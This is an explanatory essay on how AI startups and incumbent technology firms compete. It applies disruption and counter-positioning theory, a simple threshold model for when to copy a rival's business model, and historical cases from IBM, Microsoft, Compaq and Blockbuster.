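# AI, Incumbent Technology Firms and Startups: The Economics of Disruption

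## What do disruption and counter-positioning mean, and how is the AI industry built?

When a new technology reaches a market, the leading firms, called incumbents, may use it to strengthen their position, or newcomers may use it to displace them. Business scholars have studied this contest in steel, retailing, photocopiers and disk drives, and it is now happening in AI, with unusually large firms involved. The incumbents are Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a few other owners of platforms, which are products that other firms build on or need in order to reach customers. They face startups, a few of which have grown extremely fast. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $41 million in 2023 and $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026.

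Arguments about who will win rely on two ideas. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, used the term disruptive innovation for cases where newcomers start with cheap, at first inferior products and improve them until they take an incumbent's main customers. Hamilton Helmer, a strategy consultant and investor, used counter-positioning for cases where newcomers have a business model that an incumbent won't copy because copying it would hurt its existing business. Commentators often treat the two as the same. Both depend on what a firm sells and who pays for it, so it helps to know first who sells what to whom in AI.

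### The layers of the AI industry

Suppose a lawyer uses software to summarise a contract. The law firm pays the company that made the software. That company probably has no AI model, so it sends the contract to a company that does and pays for the answer. The model's owner runs it in a rented data centre, whose owner bought the chips from another company.

Chips are the bottom layer of the AI industry. Nvidia serves most of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI computation, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025). The next layer up is cloud computing, in which companies rent out data centres. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the dominant providers, and adds that changing provider can be difficult and expensive. Economists call this a switching cost.

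Foundation models come next. These are large AI models that developers train for general use and customers adapt to many tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all develop them. Developers spend huge sums on training before the first sale. Running the trained model to produce an answer, which engineers call inference, then uses computing power each time. This makes AI unlike most earlier software, where serving one more user cost almost nothing.

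Applications are the products people use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and the assistant for lawyers sold by the startup Harvey. Distribution comes last. It is the route to the user, through the phone, the browser or the office software that a company already pays for. Apple and Microsoft are strong in distribution without needing the best model.

The number of layers is a matter of convention. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, count training data as a layer and leave out distribution. Distribution should be a separate layer because much of the case for the incumbents depends on it.

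A firm can operate in more than one layer. Google designs AI chips, rents out data centres, trains the Gemini models and owns the search engine and phone software that people use to reach them. Other large American technology firms also work across the whole chain, according to a BIS bulletin covered in Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*.

This produces some odd relationships. Anthropic's are the best documented, because in October 2026 the company published a prospectus for selling shares to the public, which Forlini (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing power. They have also invested in the company, buy its models for their own use, resell them, and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might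 learn things about its business that would help them compete. By Rijo's count, it owes them at least $269 billion for computing.

Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and by April 2026 that stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. If Anthropic's Claude beats Amazon's own AI products, Amazon still benefits from this spending and from its stake. A startup's success therefore need not be an incumbent's loss, and sorting companies into winners and losers can mislead.

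The computing capacity Anthropic rents is what economists call a complementary asset, meaning something a firm needs besides the invention itself to profit from it. Distribution, data and a trusted brand are other examples. An inventor who lacks these assets has to buy them or share the proceeds with whoever owns them. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion in revenue on computing.

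How much the owner of such an asset can charge depends on how easily the inventor can go elsewhere. Anthropic spent years building software that moves its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing with Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Forlini, it has begun leasing data centres that outside partners will run for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic's willingness to spend this much on bargaining power suggests that it thinks depending on its suppliers would be very expensive.

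### Sustaining and disruptive innovation

Christensen began by asking why the leading makers of disk drives, the storage devices in computers, kept losing their lead even though they were well run and had good engineers. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) recounts his finding that incumbents usually brought a new kind of drive to market first, and kept their position, when it did better on what customers already valued, such as capacity. When a new drive offered something else, such as small size or ruggedness, newcomers led and the incumbents languished or failed.

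A sustaining innovation improves what an incumbent already sells to its existing customers, whether by a small step or a major breakthrough. A disruptive innovation starts out worse by the usual measures but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. Its first buyers are people the incumbent neglects, and it then improves until the main market wants it too.

Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, give the photocopier as an example. Xerox built fast, expensive machines for large corporations. School librarians and people running bowling leagues couldn't afford one and used carbon paper instead. In the late 1970s other firms brought out small personal copiers for these people, then gradually built a strong position in the market that Xerox cared about.

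Christensen argues that capable firms let this happen because they listen to their customers. Their best customers want a better version of the current product. A project that serves those customers has a known market and a high margin, while a project for librarians has neither. In interviews, managers at disk-drive firms described budgeting procedures that left the second kind of project short of money, though no one had decided to cancel it. Meanwhile, the main product often improves beyond what ordinary buyers need, which leaves room at the lower end of the market for a product that is merely good enough.

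This definition of disruption is narrower than everyday usage. Uber transformed the taxi business, but Christensen and his co-authors say this was not disruption, because Uber launched in San Francisco, which had plenty of taxis, and offered a better ride to people who already used them. They argue that newcomers who offer a better product to an incumbent's existing customers usually fail, because the incumbent has a strong incentive to fight back. In the disk-drive study, only 6% of the newcomers that tried this succeeded. They treat Uber as an outlier and attribute much of its success to taxi regulation, which had left the incumbents with little practice at innovating.

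That explanation may well be right, but Christensen and colleagues also treat failed disrupters as marking the theory's boundaries, and a theory that can accommodate both kinds of exception is hard to refute. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, a critical article in MIT Sloan Management Review, makes the theory easier to check by splitting it into four elements. To call an AI product disruptive in Christensen's sense is to claim all four: incumbents keep improving their products, the products overshoot what customers need, a disruptive innovation appears that the incumbents are able to answer, and they flounder anyway.

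Christensen and his colleagues later corrected the theory, and this correction is the part that matters most for AI. They came to believe that a technology is disruptive only in relation to a particular firm's way of making money. For example, the internet was a sustaining innovation for catalogue retailers, because they already took orders at a distance and shipped goods from warehouses, and it let them do more of this at a profit. It was disruptive for retailers with shops, which could not use it to improve their costs in the same way.

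### Counter-positioning

In *7 Powers*, Helmer argues that a company needs both a benefit and a barrier to earn unusually high returns for a long time. The benefit materially improves the company's cash flow through higher prices, lower costs or less need for investment, and the barrier stops competitors from copying it. Barriers are rare, but benefits are common. Helmer's example of a benefit, from an interview with the podcast Acquired, is a coffee chain that finds a better cup.

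Most of the barriers on Helmer's list, such as economies of scale, switching costs and a famous brand, favour firms that are already large or established. Counter-positioning is the one that works against them. Its benefit is a better business model, and its barrier is the harm an incumbent would do to itself by copying that model. Helmer calls this harm "collateral damage", as quoted by Moros in *7 Powers*, a set of notes on Helmer's book.

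Vanguard and Fidelity are his main example. Fidelity earned high fees from funds whose managers picked stocks. Vanguard offered index funds, which hold the whole market and charge very little. Morningstar's *Bookworm*, in retelling the case, stresses that Fidelity had everything it needed to launch its own index funds. But a customer who moved from a Fidelity stock-picking fund to a Fidelity index fund would have paid Fidelity much less. This loss of old sales to a firm's own new product is called cannibalization, and Fidelity preferred to avoid it.

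Helmer gives three reasons why an incumbent holds back, and Commoncog's *Counter-Positioning* sets them out with his nicknames.

- **Milk.** Copying would leave the whole company worth less than carrying on as before, even though the challenger will take the business in the end. Milking the old product is then the right decision for shareholders.
- **History's slave.** Copying would pay, but managers don't believe it. The new model is unproven, theirs has worked for years, and they see the newcomer through that experience. Helmer told Acquired that some bias of this kind is "almost always" present.
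- **Job security.** Copying would pay and the managers may even know it, but their own pay depends on this year's profit or the next few years', and the gain lies beyond that.

The first kind of barrier is harder to overcome than the other two. A new chief executive can take a fresh view of the market, and a board can rewrite a bonus plan, but neither can recover the lost fees. Outsiders can rarely tell the three apart during the contest, because in each case they see a large firm that isn't responding.

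This protection works only against an incumbent that would be hurt by copying the startup. Vanguard's low fees kept Fidelity away for a time but did nothing to stop another newcomer from starting index funds. The incumbent must also have a lot to lose. Rickard, in *Thinking Like a Contrarian With Counter-Positioning*, points out that a startup too small to cause pain is unnoticed rather than counter-positioned. The protection also tends to last only a few years, because a challenger that takes enough customers leaves the incumbent with less to protect. Helmer suspects that Netflix might not exist if Blockbuster had copied it a year sooner. A startup therefore needs another defence before this one runs out. Lenny's Newsletter's *Business strategy with Hamilton Helmer (author of 7 Powers)* gives the usual order for technology firms as counter-positioning, then scale, then switching costs, and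 finally a product that gains value as more people use it.

### Where the two ideas part

In both disruption and counter-positioning, a strong firm fails to answer a weaker one, but Helmer holds that neither idea implies the other. He regards the burger chain In-N-Out as counter-positioned against McDonald's, although the case involves hardly any new technology and no inferior product moving upmarket. His example of disruption without counter-positioning is Kodak. Digital photography disrupted Kodak, but the company did not hold back to protect its film business. Every's *Disrupting Disruption* recounts that Kodak spent heavily on going digital and failed anyway.

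*Disrupting Disruption* argues that Helmer's idea of counter-positioning is the better tool because it doesn't require a newcomer to start at the cheap end of the market, so it can include Tesla and Uber. That seems right, but counter-positioning explains only why incumbents refuse to change. It doesn't explain why incumbents fail when they are willing to change but lack the skills.

Helmer's definition also differs from Christensen's in requiring the newcomer's model to be profitable. A disrupter can destroy the incumbent's profits while earning none itself, or "poison the well", as Helmer put it on Acquired. Christensen's own account shows how this could happen. While the incumbent still sells to the cheap end of the market, several newcomers can make a profit by undercutting its high prices. Once it leaves, they can undercut only each other. An AI startup that sells answers for less than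 its inference costs could seriously harm an incumbent and still go bankrupt.

Michael Horn of the Christensen Institute applied disruption theory to AI when OpenAI's GPT-4o was current. He judged that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were mostly using AI to improve what they already sold. He thought Google would be the most exposed of the five if people took their questions to an assistant that Google could not earn money from the way it does from search. Outside that group, he saw Chegg, which sells homework help to students, as exposed.

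One of Horn's conditions for disruption is that incumbents feel no alarm at first and so ignore the newcomer. This condition fits the largest technology firms badly, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic. Counter-positioning is probably the more useful idea for these firms because it doesn't depend on neglect. An incumbent can understand the newcomer's approach fully and still decline to copy it.

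Disruption and counter-positioning have to be assessed firm by firm rather than for AI as a whole, because a better model can add to some of a firm's revenues and replace others. Amazon earns money when a customer of its cloud runs Claude, so a better Claude improves something Amazon already sells. Claude can also answer a student's question in a few seconds, which takes away the reason to pay Chegg.

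## When does an established firm rationally refuse to copy a better business model?

Helmer's counter-positioning depends on the harm an incumbent would do to itself by copying a newcomer. Economists have studied this kind of harm since 1962, when Kenneth Arrow argued that an invention is worth more to a firm with no profits to protect than to a monopolist. Twenty years later Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that it could be worth more to the monopolist. Which conclusion holds depends mostly on what the incumbent expects to happen if it does nothing.

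### What an incumbent stands to gain

Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year, and a new process would cut its production costs and raise its earnings to 100. If a newcomer gets the process instead, the two firms compete, and the newcomer earns 65 while the old monopolist, still using the old process, earns 15.

In Arrow's comparison, the newcomer gains 65 because it had nothing before. The monopolist gains only 40, because 60 of its 100 replaces profit it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, Gilbert (2006) points out that the effect rests on a strong assumption: nobody can threaten the monopolist, so it keeps earning 60 if it ignores the invention.

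Gilbert and Newbery dropped that assumption. In their model, the monopolist and a newcomer both spend on research, and whoever spends more gets a patent on the new process. The monopolist earns 100 if it wins and 15 if it loses, so winning is worth 85 to it. The newcomer would earn 65 by winning, so it will spend at most that much. The monopolist can therefore outspend the newcomer and remain a monopolist. Winning is worth more to the monopolist because competition lowers prices, so the two firms together would earn only 80.

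The same invention is worth 40 to the incumbent if it expects to keep its present profit without it, and 85 if it does not. An executive who asks how much a new product will add to this year's earnings is making Arrow's comparison, but the firm may lose those earnings even if it doesn't launch the product.

Gilbert acknowledges that the 1982 result holds only if the biggest spender is almost certain to win, the patent keeps everyone else out, there is no other way into the market, and the incumbent has no existing competitors. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) found that when research is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so wins less often. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, and its own research only makes that profit end sooner. This reasoning is strongest when the invention makes the old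 technology worthless. When the old technology is still a close substitute, Gilbert found plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

Free entry can also strengthen the incumbent's incentive to innovate. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* showed that the replacement effect disappears if any firm can enter the research race and the incumbent can commit to its research spending first. This is probably because the incumbent can't prolong its old profit by slowing its own research when other firms will increase theirs to make up for it.

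When the innovation is a new product, a firm may be able to sell it alongside the old one. A monopolist can offer the two to different customers at different prices and earn more than a newcomer that has only the new one. In the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer if and only if the new product is better than the old one. In Gilbert's summary, competition gives the stronger incentive when rivalry in the old product is intense and the new product makes the old one obsolete. The empirical studies in the survey offer little support for the idea that monopoly promotes new products, though few of them account for the conditions that matter in the theory.

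Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on the incumbent shutting the challenger out, which copying a business model rarely does. If Fidelity had copied Vanguard's index funds at once, Vanguard would still have been a competitor. An incumbent has a better chance of shutting out a challenger that needs something scarce that the incumbent can buy first, such as computing capacity or a default place on a phone. As the result also implies, an incumbent should compare copying with the losses it will suffer if it does not copy.

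### A simple threshold

This illustrative model does not come from a published study. An incumbent earns a margin of *m* per customer each year from its old business model. A newcomer's business model would earn it a smaller margin, *n*. The incumbent keeps all its customers if it copies the newcomer, but otherwise loses a share *d* of those remaining each year. It discounts future money at an annual rate *r*.

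A customer who pays *n* every year forever is worth *n/r* today. A customer who pays *m* but may leave is worth *m/(r + d)*, because the chance of leaving shrinks future income in the same way that discounting does. Copying pays when *n/r* is greater than *m/(r + d)*, which rearranges to:

*d > r(m/n − 1)*

Suppose the old model earns a margin of 80 per customer per year, the new one earns 40, and the discount rate is 10%. Copying the new model is then worth 400 per customer. Keeping the old model is worth 533 if the incumbent loses 5% of its customers a year, so it should not copy, but only 267 if it loses 20% a year, in which case it should. The two options are worth the same when it loses 10% of its customers a year.

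Comparing the gain and loss from waiting one more year gives the same answer more intuitively. By waiting, the incumbent earns an extra 40 per customer but loses a share *d* of its customers, each worth 400 under the new model. The gain and loss are equal when *d* is 10%. This comparison also works when customer losses start small and grow, as they usually do with a new product. The incumbent should wait while annual losses are below 10% and copy once they exceed it, so a late response isn't in itself a sign of bad management.

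The table gives the annual rate of customer loss above which copying pays, for an old margin of 80.

| New margin | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 15% | Discount rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.3% | 5% | 8.3% |
| 40 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 20 | 30% | 45% | 75% |

Switching to a business model with a modestly lower margin is worthwhile almost as soon as customers begin to leave. But if the new model earns only a quarter of the old margin, an incumbent can lose more than a quarter of its customers every year and still be right to keep the old model.

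The discount rate matters just as much. Suppose a firm loses 6% of its customers in the first year, and the loss rate rises by five percentage points each year. An owner who discounts at 10% would copy at the start of the second year, with 94 of every 100 customers left, while a manager who discounts at 25% would wait until the start of the fifth, with 56 left.

### Helmer's three reasons in these terms

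What Helmer nicknames "milk" is the case in which everyone has the numbers right and customer losses are still below the threshold.

"History's slave" is an error about *n* or *d*. Managers may believe that the new model would earn 20 when it would really earn 40, and so think the threshold is 30% instead of 10%, or they may expect too few customers to leave. Helmer told Acquired that Blockbuster's managers thought people loved browsing in the shops, and couldn't take seriously a firm that posted DVDs in red envelopes. By Helmer's account, late fees made up half of Blockbuster's income, while Netflix charged none. If dropping the fees would have halved Blockbuster's margin, its position was close to the example with margins of 80 and 40, and losing a little over 10% of its customers a year would have justified copying.

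"Job security" amounts to a high discount rate, *r*, since managers paid on short-term profit discount later years heavily. Good evidence shows that firms use high rates even without this personal motive. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collects the rates that companies mentioned in conference calls with investors, and finds large gaps between the returns firms require and their own estimates of their cost of capital. Slides titled *Sticky Discount Rates* quote the software company Intuit, which in 2014 put its cost of capital at about 9% or 9.5% and required new investments to return 15%. If such a firm faced a rival model at half the margin, using the required return instead of the cost of capital would raise the threshold from about 9% to 15%.

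Firms are also slow to revise these rates. When a firm's cost of capital changes by one percentage point, it moves its discount rate by only 0.25 points on average, according to NBER's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*. Even after twelve years or more, the change is about 0.6 points. When capital becomes cheaper, an incumbent should be more willing to give up profit now for customers later, but many will still be using a rate set years earlier.

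Outsiders can use the threshold to separate these cases, at least roughly. If an incumbent is losing customers much faster than the threshold calculated from its true cost of capital, and still won't copy, the profit left in the old product probably doesn't explain its refusal.

### What the threshold leaves out

The case for copying is strongest if it keeps every customer. Suppose it only reduces losses to 5% a year. With annual margins per customer of 80 under the old model and 40 under the new one, and a discount rate of 10%, copying is then worth 267 per customer instead of 400. The annual customer loss above which copying is worthwhile doubles from 10% to 20%. An incumbent that doubts it can match the newcomer therefore has a sound reason to wait.

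Copying may also hurt parts of the business that *n* doesn't obviously include. A fair estimate of *n* has to subtract this damage, along with the one-off cost of changing over. In the 1990s, Dell sold computers directly to customers, while its rival Compaq sold them through shops. Helmer invested in Dell, betting that Compaq would be slow to respond because direct sales would endanger its lucrative arrangements with those shops.

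Other omissions make copying look worse than it is. A cheaper product may bring in new customers, and if it brings in 50% more, a new margin of 40 is as good as 60 and the threshold falls to 3.3%. The incumbent might give up less margin by keeping the old product for customers who prefer it. It might cut its old price without changing its model. It could also make a deal with the challenger. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, found that when such deals are possible, a successful entrant licenses its invention to the incumbent rather than competing with it, because one monopolist earns more than two competitors and the firms can share the difference.

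Finally, the threshold assumes the challenger's behavior is fixed, but a real challenger can time its entry to make copying unattractive.

### When the challenger chooses its moment

*Disruptive Timing* (Chu, Li and colleagues, *Management Science*) models this choice as a game between one entrant and one incumbent. The entrant decides when to launch a product based on a new technology. The incumbent then decides whether and when to switch to that technology.

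Each product improves partly through outside progress, such as cheaper chips, which helps every firm that uses the technology, and partly through experience, which helps only firms already using it. An incumbent that switches gives up what it has learned about the old technology and starts behind the entrant on the new one. The outcome depends on whether outside progress improves the new technology faster than the old one by more than the incumbent's yearly learning adds to the old one.

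If it doesn't, the incumbent either switches at once or never switches. Every year that it spends on the old technology gives it more to abandon. An entrant facing an incumbent that could afford to switch may therefore do best by waiting until the incumbent has too much invested. Chu and colleagues suggest a possible example in Akamai, which spent more than twenty years building a worldwide network of specialised hardware that delivers web pages quickly. Cloudflare entered with software running on ordinary hardware, more than ten years after that approach had become well known, and by 2025 Akamai still did not appear able to justify switching. The researchers say they can't tell whether Cloudflare waited on purpose, but its late entry would have helped it either way.

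When the new technology improves quickly, the incumbent benefits from waiting because it can adopt a mature version later. The entrant then has reason to launch early, even with a poor product, and gain experience while the incumbent still earns good money from its old product. Samsung's first folding phone, released in 2019, had a hinge that let in dust and a screen that fingernails could scratch, and Samsung lost a great deal of money on it. By 2025 Samsung was on its seventh version, and Apple had not yet sold a folding phone.

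An early entrant may delay the incumbent's response without preventing it. The incumbent can recover late only when the new technology is improving quickly and switching to it costs fairly little. Even then, it wins back relatively little of the market, because once both firms use the same technology they improve at the same pace and the entrant keeps its head start. An incumbent with better distribution could win back more. Chu and colleagues' main conclusions about timing held when they tested a version of their model in which the incumbent has this advantage.

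An incumbent that can switch cheaply may respond immediately. The American broker Charles Schwab charged customers a commission on each trade. Robinhood, founded in 2013, charged no commission and earned its money from the trading firms that executed its customers' orders. Copying this model would cost Schwab its commissions, and the payments from trading firms could damage its reputation for acting in its customers' interest. Schwab dropped its commissions anyway and continued to operate alongside Robinhood.

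*Disruptive Timing* implies that slow progress in a new technology can be more dangerous to an incumbent than fast progress. If the technology takes ten years to become a threat, the incumbent spends those years becoming more attached to the old one. AI has improved quickly, and much of the improvement is available to anyone who can buy chips or pay for a model, which suggests that a late response has better prospects in AI than it had for Polaroid in digital photography. This inference is less secure than it looks, because the paper's economic model leaves out price cuts and acquisitions and assumes that technologies improve in a straight line. *Disruptive Timing* warns that AI and platforms often don't.

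Chu and colleagues think Google's caution after ChatGPT appeared may have been a rational delay, because chatbot answers were costly to produce and a full switch would have sacrificed a great deal of search profit. They add that at the time, an incumbent that is waiting sensibly looks the same as one that is about to fail.

### When the organisation is the obstacle

The discussion so far has assumed that the incumbent can copy the newcomer and only has to decide whether to do so. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied firms that tried to copy and failed. They distinguish between knowing how a product's parts work and knowing how the parts fit together. An architectural innovation changes how the parts fit together but leaves the parts themselves mostly unchanged.

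Their simplest example is a company that makes large ceiling fans and faces competition from small portable ones. Both kinds have a blade, a motor and a control. In a portable fan, though, the motor sits in the room beside the blade, so its size and weight affect the rest of the design in new ways. The company probably has a blade team and a motor team that meet about the issues that mattered in ceiling fans. Over the years, they have also learned which information to ignore. These habits are automatic and save time while the design is stable. When the design changes, the teams may keep discussing the wrong things.

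Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer a circuit pattern through a mask onto a silicon wafer. They gathered data on every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technology hardly changed, but the way the machines' parts fitted together changed four times, and a new firm took the lead after each change.

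Kasper Instruments held about half the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer. In 1973 it was the first to sell a proximity aligner, a machine that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer to avoid damaging either. Kasper treated this as a routine extension and only slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap. That mechanism hardly affects performance in a contact aligner, but it is critical in a proximity aligner, where its accuracy depends on how it fits with the parts around it.

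When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing of the wafers, which had usually been the cause with its older machines. When Canon introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, Kasper's engineers examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Canon went on to take 67% of proximity aligner sales over the period, against Kasper's 8%, and Kasper left the industry in 1981. Kasper also had other problems, including repeated changes of top management and difficulty with high-volume manufacturing.

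Later leaders also lost their position. Perkin-Elmer's share of sales fell from 78% in one generation of machines to 10% in the next. GCA also dismissed Nikon's machine as a copy, and its share then fell from 55% to 12% as Nikon overtook it.

In nearly every case the incumbent had invested heavily in the new generation, so neither the replacement effect nor a high discount rate explains the failure. Henderson and Clark also discuss Xerox, which Christensen uses as an example of a firm that neglected small customers. They stress that Xerox had invented the core technology and that small copiers needed little new science, yet Xerox took almost eight years of false starts to produce a competitive one. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies, because deciding to enter a neglected market may not be enough if the firm's habits lead it to build a bad product.

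The evidence comes from a single industry, and hindsight makes it easy to find blindness in a failed firm's decisions. Still, Kasper's case suggests that it is useful to check whether customers use a new feature. Nearly half the machines Kasper sold from 1974 could work in the new way, but customers rarely used them that way. An incumbent can claim to have matched a newcomer because its product has the same feature, but usage figures may show otherwise.

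### Conditions to check

The following questions can be put to any incumbent facing a new business model, using evidence that outsiders can often find.

1. How much would the incumbent earn from a customer under the new model, compared with the old one? The estimate should include damage to its other products and its partners. A small gap favours copying early.
2. How quickly are its existing customers leaving or spending less? The newcomer's growth is a poor substitute for this figure, because many of its users may never have been the incumbent's customers.
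3. What return does the incumbent require, and over what period does it pay its managers? A high required return or a short period raises the rate of loss it will tolerate.
4. Can it sell the old and new products side by side to different customers? If it can, copying costs it less.
5. Would copying the newcomer, buying it or tying up something it needs actually keep rivals out? Gilbert and Newbery's argument applies if so, and the incumbent should be willing to spend heavily. It applies weakly where many others could enter.
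6. Does the new technology improve for everyone, or mainly for the firms already using it? Progress that everyone shares makes a late recovery more likely, while progress from experience protects the early entrant.
7. What would switching cost, and is the incumbent reducing that cost while it waits? CKGSB's *Companies Can Use Timing as their Strategy in Disruptive Competition* (2026), a summary of the timing research from Chu's business school, treats this as a test of whether waiting preserves the option to move later.
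8. If the incumbent has already responded, do customers use its version for the same work as the newcomer's? Low use despite wide distribution suggests an organisational problem of the kind that Kasper had.

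## What happened to leading firms in earlier computing shifts?

IBM, Microsoft, Compaq, Blockbuster and Adobe each led a market when a different way of doing business arrived, and all of them eventually adopted at least part of it. Adobe came out stronger, Microsoft won one contest and lost another, and IBM, Compaq and Blockbuster lost their lead. Refusal to copy therefore explains only part of the incumbents' losses, because much of the damage came after they had decided to respond.

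### IBM and the personal computer

In the late 1970s IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that big organisations used for their accounts and records. Personal computers were for hobbyists and gamers, so IBM ignored them. Then office workers began buying them for spreadsheets and word processing, which meant Apple and others were selling to IBM's customers.

*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes how IBM then built its own small computer. An IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, had been studying every small computer on the market, and its leader, Bill Lowe, persuaded the company's top committee to let it build one in under a year. The group bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which had 32 employees at the time. It published technical details so that other firms could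 make compatible parts and programs, and it sold the machine through Sears and ComputerLand instead of relying on IBM's sales force.

All of this broke with IBM's habits. The chief executive, Frank Cary, protected the group by requiring any senior manager who objected to the project to travel to headquarters immediately to defend the objection, and nobody objected for a year.

The official forecast for the IBM PC was a little over 200,000 machines, and IBM sold several million of the first models. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company had it been independent. IBM put almost no existing sales at risk by entering the PC market. The competition that eventually hurt its mainframes came about a decade later, mostly from minicomputers and workstations. Bresnahan and colleagues therefore reject cannibalization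 as the cause of what went wrong.

They blame "diseconomies of scope", the costs that arise when one firm runs two businesses together. A firm can give a new business its own factory but can't easily give it a separate reputation. IBM's mainframe customers valued reliability, but its PC division had to release products quickly, as its competitors did, and some were bound to fail. In 1984 the PCjr, a home computer with a widely mocked keyboard, sold badly, and hard drives in a later model had quality problems. Mainframe managers complained that the PC division was ruining an image they had spent years building. The sales force was also unhappy that it earned no commission on computers sold at Sears.

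IBM resolved these conflicts in favour of the old business. The PC division lost its direct line to the chief executive in 1983 and its control over sales to dealers in January 1985. The division then consulted the rest of the company about new products, which were reliable but expensive and late. Compaq, a maker of IBM-compatible computers, beat IBM to the first PC with Intel's 386 processor.

IBM then redesigned the PC around a proprietary internal connection that would help it exchange data with mainframes, but few PC buyers wanted that yet. IBM also stopped selling its most popular older model in the United States. In 1988 Compaq and seven other manufacturers responded with a shared design that still worked with customers' existing expansion cards. By the early 1990s Microsoft controlled the standard the industry depended on.

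Bresnahan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be extremely difficult to work out how IBM's PC division would have fared if it had stayed independent. It would still have faced cheap compatible machines, since IBM had published what other firms needed to make them. But the division lost its independence before it lost its lead, which supports their argument.

### Microsoft, the browser and the phone

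By the mid-1990s Microsoft was the incumbent, with about 100 million people using Windows. In April 1994 employees proposed making a web browser, but senior managers decided to supply only the software that connected a PC to the internet. Bill Gates doubted that anyone would earn much from internet applications built on open standards, and Microsoft was already planning a proprietary online service.

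Netscape, a startup, then gave its browser free to households and students and charged businesses for it. This threatened Microsoft because programmers might begin writing for the browser instead of Windows, and customers could then run the same programs on any computer. A small group at Microsoft had been working on the internet in secret, and in April 1995 it arranged an evening of web browsing for Gates. A month later Gates sent a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave".

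Like IBM, Microsoft set up a separate division, which grew to 4,500 people. Its first browser, released in August 1995, was much worse than Netscape's, but its fourth, two years later, was nearly as good. Netscape's users still had little reason to switch, so Microsoft targeted people buying their first computer. Its contracts required PC makers to install Internet Explorer, and its staff threatened to retaliate against those that also supplied Netscape. PC sales were growing so fast that new users soon outnumbered Netscape's existing ones. Bresnahan and colleagues judge that Microsoft had started too late to win legally, and the American government sued.

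Microsoft's browser division wanted its product on as many computers as possible, including those with old versions of Windows. The Windows division wanted to keep it for new PCs so that people had a reason to upgrade. Microsoft eventually put the Windows managers in charge, and many of the browser's strongest supporters left. Microsoft won the browser market but gained only a small role in search, online shopping and social networking. Bresnahan and colleagues think Microsoft lost a great deal in the long run as a result, though they add that it may not have been wrong to protect Windows.

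Microsoft's experience with phones was worse. It charged manufacturers a licence fee for each phone that used its operating system. Google gave Android away and shared advertising revenue with firms that distributed it. A host of Acquired called this arrangement "less than free", a phrase borrowed from the investor Bill Gurley.

Microsoft could offer its phone operating system for free, as Google did, but it had no comparably profitable search engine to pay for it. It dropped its license fee for phones in 2014, more than five years after the first Android phone went on sale. By then app developers and buyers had settled on Android and the iPhone. Microsoft also bought Nokia's phone business that year, and in 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion related to the purchase.

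Microsoft nevertheless remained one of the world's most valuable companies. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025) credits the company with accepting the loss and building a cloud computing business, which later positioned it well for AI. A firm can lose a technology shift completely and still prosper if it has another business to move into.

### Compaq's dealers and Blockbuster's late fees

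Compaq overtook IBM as the largest PC maker in the mid-1990s, but then faced competition from Dell, which sold directly to customers. Dell paid no dealers, and it held little stock because it built each computer after receiving the order. If Compaq also sold directly, its dealers could promote other brands. It started selling some computers directly in the late 1990s but kept its dealers, and Dell passed it in 2001. Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq in 2002. Helmer's bet on Dell had been right, although Compaq was also struggling to absorb Digital Equipment, a large computer maker it had bought in 1998.

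Blockbuster, the video rental chain, is the best-known example of counter-positioning, partly because of Helmer's claim that late fees made up half of its income. Blockbuster (2006) reported $622 million in late fees for 2004, which was 10% of its $6.05 billion revenue and 14% of its rental revenue. Helmer's figure is therefore far too high if "income" means revenue.

Late fees mattered much more to Blockbuster's profit than to its revenue, because they cost little to collect. In the company's annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2005), managers estimated that late fees would have added $250 million to $300 million to operating income in 2005. Before asset write-downs, operating income was about $468 million in 2003 and $251 million in 2004, so the fees were worth over half of operating income in 2003 and all of it in 2004.

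Netflix began offering subscriptions without late fees in 1999. In the United States, Blockbuster launched an online service in August 2004 and stopped charging late fees in most of its stores in January 2005. Whether five years was too long to wait depends on which measure of profit its managers should have used. If dropping the fees would have cost Blockbuster 53% to 64% of its profit, and it discounted future money at 10% a year, the threshold formula implies it should have waited until it was losing 11% to 18% of its customers a year. Rental revenue at established stores fell by only 5.7% in 2004, and Blockbuster blamed the decline mainly on big retailers selling cheap DVDs.

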